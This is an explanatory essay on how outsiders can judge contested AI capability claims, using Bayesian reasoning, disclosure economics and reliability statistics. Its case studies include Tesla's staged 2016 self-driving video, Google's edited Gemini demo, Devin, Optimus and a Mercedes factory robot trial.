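# How outsiders can judge contested AI capability claims from public evidence

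## Judging a claim when the claimant chooses the evidence

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do a given task, under given conditions, with a given reliability and amount of human help. Companies make such claims about their products, researchers make them about models they have tested, and critics often dispute both. Most of the people who must decide whom to believe, such as investors, city officials, employers and reporters, are outsiders, who can see only what is public about the system, its internal data and its developers. Self-driving cars have the longest public record of such claims, and outsiders can now compare many old announcements with what later ran on the streets. The sharpest disputes today are about language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents. In both fields, boosters publicly argue that a capability is real or near, and skeptics argue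 that it is overstated or far off.

Outsiders usually have some evidence about a claim, but the developer has usually chosen it. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes an investor who listens to a company's officers present an audited financial statement, an earnings forecast and an "impressive demonstration" of new technology. Every item may be accurate, but the officers decided what to include and may have left out a less flattering trial. Selective disclosure means publishing only the results that favor the publisher. An outsider can reason about it with a little probability theory and some results from the economics of disclosure, provided that the claim is definite enough to be true or false.

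### The parts of a claim

Many claims are not that definite. Suppose a company announces, "Our car can drive itself downtown." The sentence leaves seven things unspecified, and each can make a small achievement look like a large one.

| Part of the claim | A modest reading | An ambitious reading |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | One test car with extra sensors and specially tuned software | The car and software that customers can buy |
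| Task | Keeping its lane between junctions | Whole trips, with pick-up, roadworks and parking |
| Conditions | Six mapped streets on dry mornings | Any downtown street, at night and in rain |
| Reliability | It has finished the trip once | It finishes 9,999 trips in 10,000 |
| Human help | An engineer at the wheel takes over when necessary | Nobody in the car, and nobody steering from elsewhere |
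| Cost | A support crew follows each car | The ride costs less than a taxi |
| Date | The company expects it next year | The service runs today |

Even with only two readings of each part, the sentence can mean 128 different things. A booster who reads it as in the right-hand column and a skeptic who reads it as in the left-hand column can argue for years while agreeing on all the facts.

Developers and regulators of self-driving cars have fixed terms for two of these rows. The operational design domain is the set of places, speeds, weather and hours in which the developer intends a driving system to work. Driverless operation means that a vehicle drives itself within those conditions and needs no human driver. This is Level 4 on the scale from 0 to 5 published by SAE International, an engineering standards body; Level 5 removes the limit on conditions. A safety driver is a person in the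 vehicle who watches the system and can take over, so a car with a safety driver aboard may be progressing toward driverless operation but has not demonstrated it. People outside the vehicle can also help, either by giving it advice or permission (remote assistance) or by steering it directly (remote driving). A disengagement occurs when the system or the safety driver switches off a test vehicle's self-driving mode.

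None of these terms can substitute for the others. A shuttle that circles one parking lot at walking pace with nobody aboard is driverless, but its operational design domain is only that parking lot. Claims about language models need similar questions: whether the model is the public one or an internal one, which tools it had, how many answers it produced before a person chose the good one, and what all the attempts cost.

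Vague claims are also harder to check. Sanford Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a doctor who calls himself "the best ulcer doctor in the world". That is hard to verify, chiefly because he doesn't say in what respect he is the best. A patient could check his medical school, his class standing and the number of malpractice suits against him. When a company could easily supply checkable details like these but makes only a vague claim, the modest reading of that claim is safer.

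### Prior odds and the likelihood ratio

Once the claim is definite, an outsider can use Bayes' theorem to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change the claim's probability. The new odds that the claim is true are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The prior odds are the odds before considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

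Suppose a company claims that its cars can operate without drivers across a named district. An outsider judges that about one in five comparable announcements held up, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. The company then has a car drive a hard route in front of reporters, and the car succeeds. If the claim is true, the chance of this success was 90%. If it is false, a weaker system might still have managed the route on a good day, say with a probability of 30%. The likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3. Multiplying the prior odds by 3 gives 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. The outsider should take the claim much more seriously than before but still think it more likely false than true.

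The inputs are judgments, and two careful people will choose different ones. The method separates disagreement about the starting odds from disagreement about the strength of the evidence. A booster who began at even odds ends at 3 to 1, or 75%. A skeptic who began at 1 to 19 ends at 3 to 19, or about 14%. They remain far apart although both gave the drive the same weight. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, generalized this. He counts one observation as more favorable than another if it leaves a person with a higher opinion of the quality in question whatever that person believed beforehand, short of certainty. He proved that this holds exactly when the likelihood ratio, for any higher quality against any lower one, is larger for that observation. So people with opposed starting points can agree on what counts as good news. An observation that is equally probable at every level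 of quality is neutral in Milgrom's terms. Much publicity comes close to this, because a confident press release is about as likely from a company that has the capability as from one that only hopes to have it.

Selecting the evidence weakens it by lowering its likelihood ratio. Suppose that the car in the example had five tries instead of one, on closed roads and without reporters, and that the company released a film of the best one. If the claim is true, at least one success in five is practically certain. If it is false, each try still has a 30% chance of success, and the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The likelihood ratio drops from 3 to 1.2, even though the film shows the same drive, and the outsider's probability moves only from 20% to 23%. With ten tries the ratio is about 1.03, and the film is almost no evidence. This assumes that the tries are independent.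 An outsider makes roughly the same assumption when multiplying the ratios of several pieces of evidence, so three films from one rehearsed route should not be counted as three separate pieces of evidence.

### Why silence can count against a claim

The hidden tries also raise the question of what to conclude from results that a company does not publish. Grossman and Milgrom both showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, hiding bad results cannot work. The process by which hiding fails is called "unraveling", and an example with five quality grades is enough to show it.

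Suppose a system has a grade from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The developer knows the grade, but outsiders know only that all five grades are equally likely. The developer wants outsiders to think as well of the system as possible. It can publish proof of the grade for free but cannot fake the proof, so it can only publish it or stay silent.

If systems are graded from 1 to 5 and no developer publishes, outsiders assign every system the average grade, 3. The developer of a grade 5 system therefore does better to publish and get credit for a 5. Outsiders know this, so they assume an unpublished system is between 1 and 4, with an average of 2.5. The developer of a grade 4 system then does better to publish as well. The average for unpublished systems falls to 2, so the developer with a 3 publishes, and then to 1.5, so the developer with a 2 publishes. Only grade 1 remains, so outsiders assign an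 unpublished system a 1, and its developer gains nothing by staying silent.

Grossman gives the example of a seller whose boxes can hold up to 100 apples. A seller who says a box holds "at least six apples" reveals that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Buyers assume the lowest quality consistent with the statement. They can do this without any experience of the seller, so the argument also covers a company that is alone in offering something new. A careful reader treats capability claims the same way, taking "over 90% on our internal tests" to mean just over 90% and "in a growing number of cities" to mean two cities.

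In Milgrom's version, a salesman has many pieces of data and may conceal any of them but may not misreport them. If buyers can detect concealment, he discloses everything relevant. Milgrom then adds the more realistic assumption that buyers can take in only a few of the observations. The salesman reports the most favorable ones, and buyers assume that the others are no better than the worst one he showed. Similarly, an outsider who sees a company's four best scores can assume that the omitted scores are no higher than the lowest of the four.

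### Where the argument breaks down

*Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a survey by Dranove and Jin (2010), lists eight assumptions behind the unraveling argument, including that quality has a single well-defined dimension, that sellers know their own quality, that disclosure costs nothing and that buyers draw rational conclusions from silence. For capability claims, the three conditions that matter most are that the evidence would be verifiable, that it would be free to publish, and that outsiders know it exists. When all three hold, outsiders can read silence as bad news.

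The last of these conditions usually fails for AI companies. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, and Milgrom's can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know," but outsiders usually cannot tell what an AI company knows. Suppose, in the five-grade example, that half of all developers have never run the test that would establish their grade. They publish nothing because they have no result, and their systems average 3. A developer with a proven 1 or 2 can now hide among them. The average silent system, counting both groups, is about 2.6, so developers with a proven 3 or better publish and those with a 1 or 2 keep quiet. Silence is still mildly bad news, but it no longer reveals a developer's grade. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) examines why managers withhold information that is not a trade secret, and one answer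 is that outsiders are unsure what the managers know.

Sometimes a company's later disclosure shows that it was only pretending to lack evidence. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, describe a case in which investors learn bad news from another source and the managers then release figures showing that things are less bad than feared. The managers evidently had the figures all along. An outsider can watch for the same sequence after an accident or a critical test. If a company produces detailed numbers within days, it could have produced them the month before.

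Costs weaken the argument in another way. Suppose publishing costs the equivalent of 1.25 grades, perhaps because the proof would show rivals how the system works. A developer with a 5 publishes, because it nets 3.75 rather than the average of 3. A developer with a 4 also publishes, netting 2.75 rather than 2.5. But a developer with a 3 would net only 1.75 by publishing and gets 2 by staying silent, so the process stops there, and a developer with a decent system stays silent. At a cost of 1.75 grades, even a developer with a 4 stays silent. Richardson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, describes the general results, which Verrecchia published in 1983 and 1990. A higher fixed cost raises the quality at which a company starts to disclose, and more precise information lowers it, because withholding precise information harms a company more.

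Companies can also choose not to collect evidence. Dranove and Jin describe work showing that a duty to publish everything may lead sellers to collect less, as when a drug company runs fewer studies of side effects. Sellers may also hold back good results, because a seller with a high score this year may fear having to publish next year's, which may well be lower.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a game in which senders could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed what was favorable and withheld what was not, and their beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average. Many receivers were not skeptical enough when information was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Dranove and Jin note that restaurants did not usually show their hygiene reports until regulators forced them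 to. Companies can often benefit from withholding unfavorable information, and outsiders who correct for this have an advantage over those who do not.

The correction for silence should depend on how much more likely a company with a bad record is to stay silent than one with a good record. Every company that runs a fleet of cars logs its miles and crashes, so the totals exist, and publishing them gives away little. Suppose 95% of operators with a good record would publish them, and 35% of those with a bad one. Silence is then 5/65 as probable from a good operator, a likelihood ratio of 1 to 13, which lowers prior odds of 1:4 to 1:52. Few companies of either kind would publish an account of how a model was trained, say 30% of good ones and 20% of bad ones, so silence there lowers the probability that the company is a good one only from 20% to 18%. A series of figures that a company used to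 publish and then dropped should be treated more like the fleet totals, because the company has already shown that the data exist and that it can release them. Where proof is too expensive, something the company stakes on its claim, such as the warranties that Grossman also analyzed, can take its place.

### Succeeding once, succeeding reliably and failing

Full disclosure doesn't settle what the results prove. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a successful test sets a lower bound on a system's capability, meaning that the system can do at least what it did in the test. For an outsider, that result is tied to the conditions in every row of the table above. If a car completed one mapped route on a dry morning with an engineer aboard, the test shows only that it can complete that route once under those conditions.

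Showing that a system is reliable takes more trials than most people expect. A car that fails on 3% of its trips still has about a one in twenty chance of completing 100 trips in a row without a failure. As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3/n. To support a claim of one failure in 10,000 trips, a company would need about 30,000 trips without a failure.

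An average score can also hide what kind of reliability a system has. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy. Its measure of outcome consistency involves running each task several times, taking the success rate p and computing (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents both score 50%. If one solves the same half of the tasks every time, its consistency is 1, and if the other solves each task half the time, its consistency is 0. A user can give the first agent only the tasks it is good at, but can't do this with the second. Other measures cover how far performance drops when someone rephrases the instruction or a tool breaks, whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results, and how much harm its failures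 do. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI models) and found that 24 months of releases had brought clear gains in accuracy but only small ones in reliability. They also point out that a less capable system can be highly reliable within its limits, which is the idea behind an operational design domain.

Some researchers build reliability into the definition of a capability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present only if average performance stays well above a baseline and holds up under small changes of wording. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks into those a model almost never solves, those it solves inconsistently and those it solves reliably, so that a lucky guess does not count as a skill. When boosters cite a single striking success and skeptics cite a single silly mistake, both examples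 often come from the middle group.

Failures are the hardest results to interpret. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against treating one failed item as a missing capability, since the cause may be an ambiguous question, an unstable answer or a fault in the scoring software. A low score on a whole benchmark can also understate what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart note that GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, initially exploited 5% of one common type of flaw in CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. The same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts after Project Naptime gave it better tools and a better procedure.

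Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests cannot establish upper bounds on what a model can do, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out its best performance. That strictness makes sense for their purpose, which is ruling out catastrophe, but an outsider who only needs a probability can be less strict. How much a failure counts depends on how likely the testers were to succeed if the model had the capability. If a brief trial would have brought the capability out half the time, failure halves the odds that the model has it. If skilled, motivated people spent months on it and would have brought it out 95% of the time, failure divides the odds by twenty. *The Master Key Hypothesis* similarly distinguishes latent capabilities, which better prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which require new training. In either case, the finding applies only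 to the version tested.

A claim of reliability is much easier to refute than a claim of capability. If a company states that its car completes 999 trips in 1,000, one bad trip proves little, but three failures in a random sample of 100 trips would happen by chance less than once in 5,000 such samples. The sample has to be random because critics select evidence too. A skeptic who posts a chatbot's absurd answer may have asked fifty questions to get it, and a company may have filmed five drives to get one good one. In both cases, the reader needs to know the number of tries.

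## Demonstrations and videos

A company that publishes a video of its system at work rarely tells viewers how many takes it filmed. This weakens the evidence, because an unreliable system can produce a good take if it gets enough tries. If a system succeeds at a task with probability p, the chance of at least one good take in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that succeeds 20% of the time is too unreliable for most work, but in 20 tries it has a 98.8% chance (1 − 0.8²⁰) of producing at least one good take. A system that succeeds 95% of the time is practically certain to produce one, so the video does little to show which of the two systems the company has.

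Now suppose the company announces a single attempt beforehand and makes it in public. The better system succeeds with probability 95% and the worse one with probability 20%, so a success has a likelihood ratio of 4.75. The table shows the same comparison for other numbers of tries and includes a much weaker system that succeeds 2% of the time.

| Tries | Chance of a good take from a 20% system | Likelihood ratio, 95% system against 20% system | Chance of a good take from a 2% system | Likelihood ratio, 95% system against 2% system |
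|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.75 | 2% | 47.5 |
| 5 | 67% | 1.49 | 10% | 10.4 |
| 20 | 98.8% | 1.01 | 33% | 3.0 |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 1.00 | 87% | 1.2 |

A demonstration remains informative over more attempts if a weak system would almost never manage the feat. It therefore helps to ask both how easily a weak system could have succeeded by luck and how many attempts the company could have made. A chatbot developer can run one prompt a thousand times in an afternoon, while a carmaker needs a car, a driver and a dry road for every take.

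An outsider who does not know the number of tries can average over the possibilities. If one take and 20 takes seem equally likely, a system that succeeds on 20% of tries produces the video with probability 59%, and one that succeeds on 95% does so with probability 97.5%, a ratio of 1.6. Even this ratio overstates the evidence for the stronger system, because a company with a weak system has more reason to keep filming.

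### What else a viewer cannot see

Editors can cut pauses and mistakes from a video, engineers can rehearse one route until the system manages it, and a person in another room can steer. The footage looks the same as it would without these tricks, but it supports a weaker claim about the system's reliability, the conditions it can handle, or how much it can do without human help.

A demonstration can also succeed because its surroundings were made easy. In October 2016 Otto, a self-driving truck startup owned by Uber, sent a load of beer down a Colorado highway with the driver in the sleeper compartment. *More thoughts on the self driving car* (Piekniewski, 2016) quotes one of the trip's organizers, who said that the truck first had to complete the route eight times with a driver in the cab who never took over, and that the road was swept of debris. The eight rehearsals are better evidence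 than the delivery. A system that completes the route 95% of the time would complete eight runs in a row about two times in three, while one that completes it 20% of the time would do so fewer than three times in a million. But we can't tell from the quoted account whether there were failed runs in between, and all eight runs were on the same road.

Viewers may overestimate a machine by assuming that its skills generalize the way a person's do. If a person drives smoothly through one city, viewers can safely assume that the person could also drive in the next, but a self-driving car may not be able to. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has warned that a humanoid robot's shape leads people to expect human abilities it may lack.

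### Tesla's video of October 2016

On October 19, 2016, Tesla announced that all its new cars would have the hardware for full self-driving, and soon afterward it released a video. The video shows a Model X driving from a house in Menlo Park, California, to Tesla's headquarters in Palo Alto and parking. It opens with the text "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons," followed by a statement that he is doing nothing and the car is driving itself. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, tweeted that the car had made the trip with "no human input at all".

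Outsiders had little evidence that month except the video. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Proof Video For Its Self-Driving Tech Is Some Fantasy Land Bullshit* objected that the conditions were too easy, with "crystal clear" weather, fresh lane lines and simple highway merges. After Tesla released a second video in November, Morris (2016), in *Watch a Tesla Drive Itself through Crowded Urban Streets*, concluded that it showed "at least level 4 autonomy", since the human "doesn't have to do anything". He added that it could not prove the system ready for wide release. A viewer cannot tell from one successful drive whether the system can reliably drive without human help or just happened not to need it that time.

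The first check came from Tesla's own report to California, which requires companies with a self-driving test permit to report their self-driving miles and disengagements each year. The state released the 2016 reports on February 1, 2017, according to WonderHowTo's *2016 Disengagement Reports Show Waymo Absolutely Crushing the Competition*. BloombergNEF reported that Tesla's four test cars had driven 550 miles with 182 disengagements. About 530 of those miles were in October. The Drive's *Former Tesla Employees Say 2016 ‘Full Self-Driving’ Video Was Staged* later calculated from the same filing that 97% of the disengagements happened between October 14 and 17, at an average of one every 2.94 miles.

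These figures allow a rough estimate of how hard the video was to get. If disengagements came at random at that rate, a car would complete a three-mile route without one about 36% of the time, and a ten-mile route about 3% of the time. The four days of driving covered about 520 miles, enough for about 52 attempts at a ten-mile route, which would give about an 83% chance of at least one run without a disengagement. The filing does not list attempts, and engineers were presumably fixing faults as they went. Still, a car that needed a takeover every three miles could very probably have produced the video.

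Early in 2017, several reporters linked Tesla's disengagements to a promotional video. Harris noted in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* that nearly all of them fell in one long October weekend, "possibly during the filming of a promotional video". A source told the car news site Electrek the same thing, according to its article *Tesla had 4 self-driving Model X prototypes last year*. Consumer Watchdog carried an account that almost all the disengagements happened on wet roads over three rainy days, whereas Jalopnik had seen a film shot in perfect weather. A year later, Electrek reported that Tesla had tested no fully autonomous cars on California roads in 2017. This was weak evidence, because Tesla also tested on private tracks and in other states, but it fitted poorly with the idea that the capability was nearly ready.

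Details of the filming did not come out until December 2021, when the New York Times published interviews with 19 former Tesla employees. Two former engineers said Tesla had charted the route and mapped it in 3D beforehand, which customers' cars could not do. Three people who had worked on the video described a crash into a roadside barrier on Tesla property.

Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, confirmed most of this under oath in July 2022, in a lawsuit over a fatal 2018 crash. Reuters made his testimony public on January 17, 2023. He testified that the car had followed a predetermined route with 3D mapping, that drivers had intervened during test runs, and that a car had hit a fence in Tesla's parking lot while trying to park with no driver. Asked whether the video showed what a production car could do at the time, he answered, "It does not." He said its purpose was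 to portray "what was possible to build into the system".

Two days later Bloomberg reported on internal emails from 2016. Musk had dictated the video's opening text, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Directed Tesla Autopilot Video Saying Car Drove Itself* (2023). Gizmodo quoted more of the emails, in which Musk told the team that "it is fine to hardcode some of it", because Tesla would supply the real code later. He also said he would tell the world what the car would be able to do in future. After a fourth version, he complained that the jump cuts were visible and that the video "needs to feel like one continuous take".

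Electrek's *Here’s the real story behind Tesla’s ‘staged’ self-driving video* (2023) defended Tesla, arguing that the car really had driven the route, in a film it called unedited, and that the testimony added little to what anyone could have known since 2017. It is right about the date, since a reader of the filing could have rejected the on-screen claim less than four months after the video, almost six years before an executive confirmed the reasons. But the emails about jump cuts cast doubt on the description of the film as unedited. The on-screen text was in the present tense and may have been true of the driver in the chosen take, but drivers who had to intervene in the test runs were not there only for legal reasons.

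Electrek also pointed out that by 2023 a customer's Tesla with the Full Self-Driving Beta software could drive the same route, though a driver still had to supervise. In 2021 a Tesla lawyer told California regulators that the final release of the company's city-streets feature would remain at Level 2, meaning a driver aid that needs constant supervision.

### Gemini, Devin and Optimus

Google's December 2023 video of its Gemini model misled viewers through editing. In it, a man draws, moves objects and makes hand gestures, and the model appears to watch and answer aloud in real time. Google admitted in the video's description that it had shortened the answers and cut the delays. When the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked how the company had made the video, Google confirmed to her, and later to the BBC, that staff had given the model still images and typed prompts, according to the BBC's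 *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*.

Outsiders could have found this out on the first day from Chen (2023), *How it’s Made*, a post on a Google blog for developers that gives the prompts behind a scene in which the model recognizes a game of rock, paper, scissors. Shown the fist alone, Gemini described a person knocking on a wooden door. It named the game only after staff showed it all three hand pictures together with a hint that it was a game. Fortune (2023) reported that Sissie Hsiao, the Google vice president in charge of its chatbot, told a conference the video was "completely real". She meant that the prompts and answers were genuine, which was true, but viewers had been impressed by the speed and the seemingly live video. The product later caught up with the video. AI Engineer's *Building a Multimodal Study Agent with Gemini* (2026) covers a talk in which a Google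 DeepMind engineer built an application on Gemini that takes images, audio and video and converses in real time.

The startup Cognition introduced Devin in March 2024 as the first AI software engineer. Cognition said one of its videos showed Devin earning money from messy jobs on the freelance site Upwork. In April the programmer Carl Brown analyzed the video on his YouTube channel, Internet of Bugs. The client had asked for instructions for running a piece of software on a cloud server, and Devin had done something else. Some of the errors Devin fixed were in files it had written itself. Brown did the job in a little over half an hour, while timestamps on the screen suggested that Devin had taken many hours. He used only the video and the public job posting, so any patient programmer could have made the same checks. Brown also praised parts of what Devin did, and objected mainly to the claim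 about Upwork.

In January 2025, three researchers at the AI lab Answer.AI reported a proper trial, in which they used Devin for a month on 20 of their own tasks. They counted 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 unclear results. Even if the unclear results were all successes, a system able to finish half of such tasks would succeed on 6 or fewer only about 6% of the time. Devin later improved, and Cognition reported in late 2025 that customers were accepting 67% of Devin's proposed code changes, up from 34% a year earlier, though customers choose which jobs to give it.

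Tesla's Optimus robots poured drinks and chatted with guests at a company event near Los Angeles in October 2024, but Musk did not tell the audience that people were assisting the robots remotely. Guests soon posted videos in which a robot said that a person was assisting it. Robert Scoble, a technology commentator who attended, reported the remote operation within a day, and added that a Tesla engineer had told him the robot walked on its own. Bloomberg confirmed the remote operation a few days later. In January 2026, Musk told investors that Optimus was not yet doing a material amount of work in Tesla's factories.

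### A success rate from a Mercedes-Benz factory

When Google DeepMind released a new robot model on November 10, 2026, it published a success rate along with its pictures. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents the model as the company's most capable for turning images and instructions into movement. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96% of the time.

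This is much better evidence than a video, because it includes failures and the robot worked in a real factory. But 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, how long the task took, or the pace of the line. The number of trials matters because 24 successes out of 25 and 960 out of 1,000 are both 96%, but the first is compatible with a true success rate from about 80% to nearly 100%, and the second with one from about 95% to 97%.

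A factory manager would also ask what counted as one trial. If a trial was one bracket and a container holds ten, only about two containers in three would come out right (0.96¹⁰ is 66%). If it was a whole container, the robot is far more reliable. The manager would need to know whether a failure meant a dropped bracket that the robot picked up again or a wrong part that reached a car, and whether a worker had to step in. Nobody can compare the robot's cost with a worker's without knowing its pace, because it might take three robots to do one worker's job.

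Laboratory results released at the same time suggest how far the 96% success rate can be generalized. *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that the new model closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts, moved a hanging mug to a table in 75%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. The previous model had scored 0%, 29% and 0%. These are large gains, and a developer willing to publish a 52% success rate is probably not hiding every weak result. But the results also show that a robot that handles brackets reliably can still fail at sweeping about half the time.

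### What makes a demonstration informative

One way a company can make its demonstration stronger evidence is to preregister it, which means announcing the task, the conditions, the number of tries and the definition of success before the first try. Outsiders can check whether it did this. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a system succeeds 95% of the time and an 80% chance that it succeeds only 20% of the time. One preregistered success raises the probability of the better system from 20% to 54%, and a second, independent success raises it to 85%. A video chosen from 20 takes leaves it at 20%. The announcement has to be binding, so an attempt that the company quietly cancels should count as a failure.

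An unedited video with a clock in view, and a second camera on anyone who could be holding a controller, would have shown the pauses cut from the Gemini video and the people controlling Optimus. These measures don't prevent selective publication, because a company can film 50 unedited runs and publish only one.

A company is less able to rehearse or hard-code a demonstration when outsiders choose the task. If a reporter names the destination after getting into a self-driving car, the company cannot have mapped only that route. Critics select their examples too, so it is fairer to both sides to draw destinations at random from the area where the company claims the car works. This also tests the claim about the area.

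The most useful thing a company can add to a demonstration video is a count of all the attempts, with the failures described. If it reports 38 successes in 40 runs, outsiders can infer that the true success rate is probably between 83% and 99%, which they can't do from a video alone. Tesla had a count of its disengagements in October 2016, and outsiders saw it the following February because California required Tesla to report it.

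## Sensors, computers and human helpers

Anyone can see whether a self-driving car has a sensor tower on its roof, a person behind the wheel or a second car following it, and can look up a chip's specifications. A company chooses which drives to film, but it cannot easily hide the hardware on cars that strangers photograph every day.

Equipment is better evidence of what a system can't do than of what it can. If a car lacks a part that a task needs, the claim that it can do the task is false, even if a video seems to show otherwise. If the car has the part, that is only weak evidence for the claim, because any company with enough money can install a sensor. It is hard to establish which parts a task needs, and engineers have argued about that for well over a decade.

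### How cameras, lidar and radar measure distance

A camera records the color and brightness of the light arriving from each direction, but not how far it has traveled, so software has to work out the distance. It can learn from examples how large a truck or a pedestrian looks at various distances. It can also compare two views from different places, as a person's brain does with two eyes. If two cameras are a distance B apart and an object shifts by d pixels between their pictures, the object's distance is Z = fB/d, where f is the focal length in pixels. Distant objects shift very little, so the error grows with the square of the distance. With cameras 30 cm apart, a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a matching error of half a pixel, the estimate is off by about 70 cm at 20 meters and by about 17 meters at 100 meters. Cameras also lose detail in darkness, glare and fog, and the software may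 not recognize objects that were rare in its training examples.

Lidar sends out pulses of laser light and times the echoes. A pulse travels to an object 100 meters away and back in about 0.67 microseconds, and a timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 cm. Car lidars are usually accurate to a few centimeters, though *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a blog post by Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, claims "millimeter precision". Lidar can measure the distance to an overturned trailer just as it can to a car, because the measurement doesn't depend on recognizing the object. But fog, heavy rain, snow and dust scatter the light, very dark or mirror-like surfaces return little of it, and lidar can't distinguish a red traffic light from a green one.

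Radar times echoes too, using radio waves, which pass through fog and rain much better. The echo's change in frequency also gives the object's speed directly. However, radar's resolution is coarse. At 100 meters, a radar that can only separate objects 4 degrees apart merges everything within a width of 7 meters, about two lanes. Radar also picks up strong echoes from bridges and road signs, so engineers often program the software to ignore stationary objects.

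A person watching the road can make up for a sensor's failure. Without one, the car has to detect the failure itself, and a second kind of sensor gives it something to check against. Suppose cameras miss one hazard in 10,000 and lidar also misses one in 10,000. If the misses are independent, both miss the same hazard once in 100 million. But if 5% of the cameras' misses have a cause that also makes the lidar fail, such as dense fog, both fail about once in 200,000, which is 500 times as often. A second sensor therefore helps most when it fails for different reasons than the first, whereas eight cameras feeding one neural network share many causes of failure.

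A second sensor doesn't help if the software discards what it detects. In May 2016, a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a trailer crossing a Florida highway, and the Tesla's driver died. The car had a camera and a radar. Tesla said that Autopilot had not noticed the white trailer against a bright sky, and Musk said that the software filtered out radar echoes that looked like overhead signs.

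### Whether cameras are enough

Supporters of the camera-only approach start from the fact that people drive using their eyes. Road authorities design signs, signals and lane markings to be seen, so every self-driving car needs cameras and software that understands their pictures. Supporters argue that if the software understands a scene well enough to drive through it, it will also judge distances well enough. Human crashes mostly come from inattention, alcohol, fatigue and bad decisions rather than poor eyesight, and a car with cameras on every side never gets distracted. Cameras are also cheap enough to put in millions of cars, which then record the rare events that developers need for training. Musk adds that extra sensors create conflicts, asking in an August 2025 post, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" The Florida crash lends some support to his concern.

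Opponents reply that a driverless fleet must be judged by its rarest errors. The United States has about one crash death per 80 million miles driven, so a car could drive one family for a lifetime without a serious mistake and still be far more dangerous than a human driver. Rare errors tend to involve things unlike anything in the training data. A camera-only car has no other way to measure its distance from such an object, while lidar still detects something solid 40 meters ahead. A car with both sensors can also slow down when they disagree, though this causes some needless braking, whereas a car with only the mistaken sensor would make the same mistake without warning. Cost is a weaker objection to lidar than it used to be, because a unit cost about $75,000 early in Google's project and some now cost a few hundred dollars.

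The disagreement is mainly about how rare the worst mistakes of camera software can become. That depends on the software and its training data, which photographs don't show. The equipment does show that Waymo has moved partway toward its opponents. Its sixth-generation system, announced in 2024, has 13 cameras and 4 lidars, down from 29 and 5 in the previous generation.

Waymo says its 200 million miles make it clear that safe driverless operation at scale takes more than cameras. Those miles are good evidence that its own combination of sensors works, and they refute Musk's 2019 remark that anyone relying on lidar was "doomed". They can't show that cameras alone would fail, since Waymo's driverless cars have always carried lidar. Waymo could test this by replaying its recorded drives without the lidar data and counting the hazards the software then missed, but its post reports no such comparison.

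### Tesla's Hardware 3 computer

Tesla's hardware announcement of October 2016, made shortly before its video, was easier to check. The company said that "all Tesla cars being produced now have full self-driving hardware". The cars had eight cameras, a forward radar, short-range ultrasonic sensors and an Nvidia computer. No car with equipment like this had yet driven itself unsupervised on ordinary streets, so the statement was a forecast about software that Tesla had not yet written. Tesla used the claim to sell a package called Full Self-Driving (FSD) for as much as $15,000, according to Electrek's *Tesla still has no real plan for Hardware 3 owners promised FSD* (2026). *Elon Musk admits Teslas will need new hardware for FSD* reports that the company later deleted the 2016 post.

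In 2019 Tesla introduced its own computer, Hardware 3 (HW3), and installed it free in older cars whose owners had bought FSD. In 2023 it began replacing HW3 with a faster computer, now called AI4. Quartz (2026) reports that in January 2025 Musk said Tesla would have to upgrade the HW3 computers of FSD buyers, which would be "painful and difficult". It also reports that in October 2025 his finance chief told investors the company had "not completely given up" on HW3. On the earnings call of April 22, 2026, Musk said that HW3 "simply does not have the capability to achieve unsupervised FSD" and has an eighth of AI4's memory bandwidth. Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026) reports that the cameras in these cars also fall short.

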